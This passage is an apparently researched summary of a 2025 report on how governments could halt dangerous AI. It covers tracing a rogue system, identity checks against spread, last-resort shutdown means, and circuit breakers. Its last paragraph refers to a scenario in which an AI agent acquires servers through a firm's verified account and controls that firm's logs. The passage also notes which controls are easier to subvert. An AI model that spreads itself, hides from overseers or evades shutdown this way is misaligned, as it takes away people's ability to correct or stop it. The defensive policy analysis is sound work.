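Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments would need in place before they could stop dangerous AI. They work at MIRI, which favours international limits on AI development, and much of their list concerns a planned halt. For an emergency, they propose four kinds of measure:

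1. Ways to trace a rogue system to the hardware it is running on, for example through its internet address.
2. Obstacles to its spread, such as identity checks by cloud companies, financial services and websites that offer online work.
3. Last-resort means of shutdown. They suggest research into cutting off parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic weapons and cyberweapons.
4. Circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one place does not spread.

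Barnett and colleagues say shutting down a system confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers, and think it might be impossible to trace. The first two measures are therefore the most valuable, because they could prevent a situation where only the third is left.

Barnett and colleagues also grade how ready the technology is for a planned halt. They judge that there are no technological obstacles to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting work at the level of a whole data centre. They give a low rating, meaning that even working prototypes are lacking, to chips that report their own location or enforce limits, to monitoring personal computers, and to models that resist fine-tuning. These were preliminary estimates from mid-2025. Nvidia's location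 software has since become compulsory for some customers, but it runs as ordinary software, which Barnett and colleagues consider easier to subvert than hardware controls.

Identity checks would not have stopped the agent in the Brown scenario from getting its first servers, because the firm was a genuine customer with a verified account. The cloud or colocation company would also have to notice when an existing customer's use changed sharply, and know whom to call without relying on the customer's systems, since the agent controlled the firm's logs. Governments could prepare for the remaining steps without new technology by keeping a current list of data-centre operators and network companies, agreeing in advance which court would hear an urgent request, and practising switching off a leased server while the generators are running.
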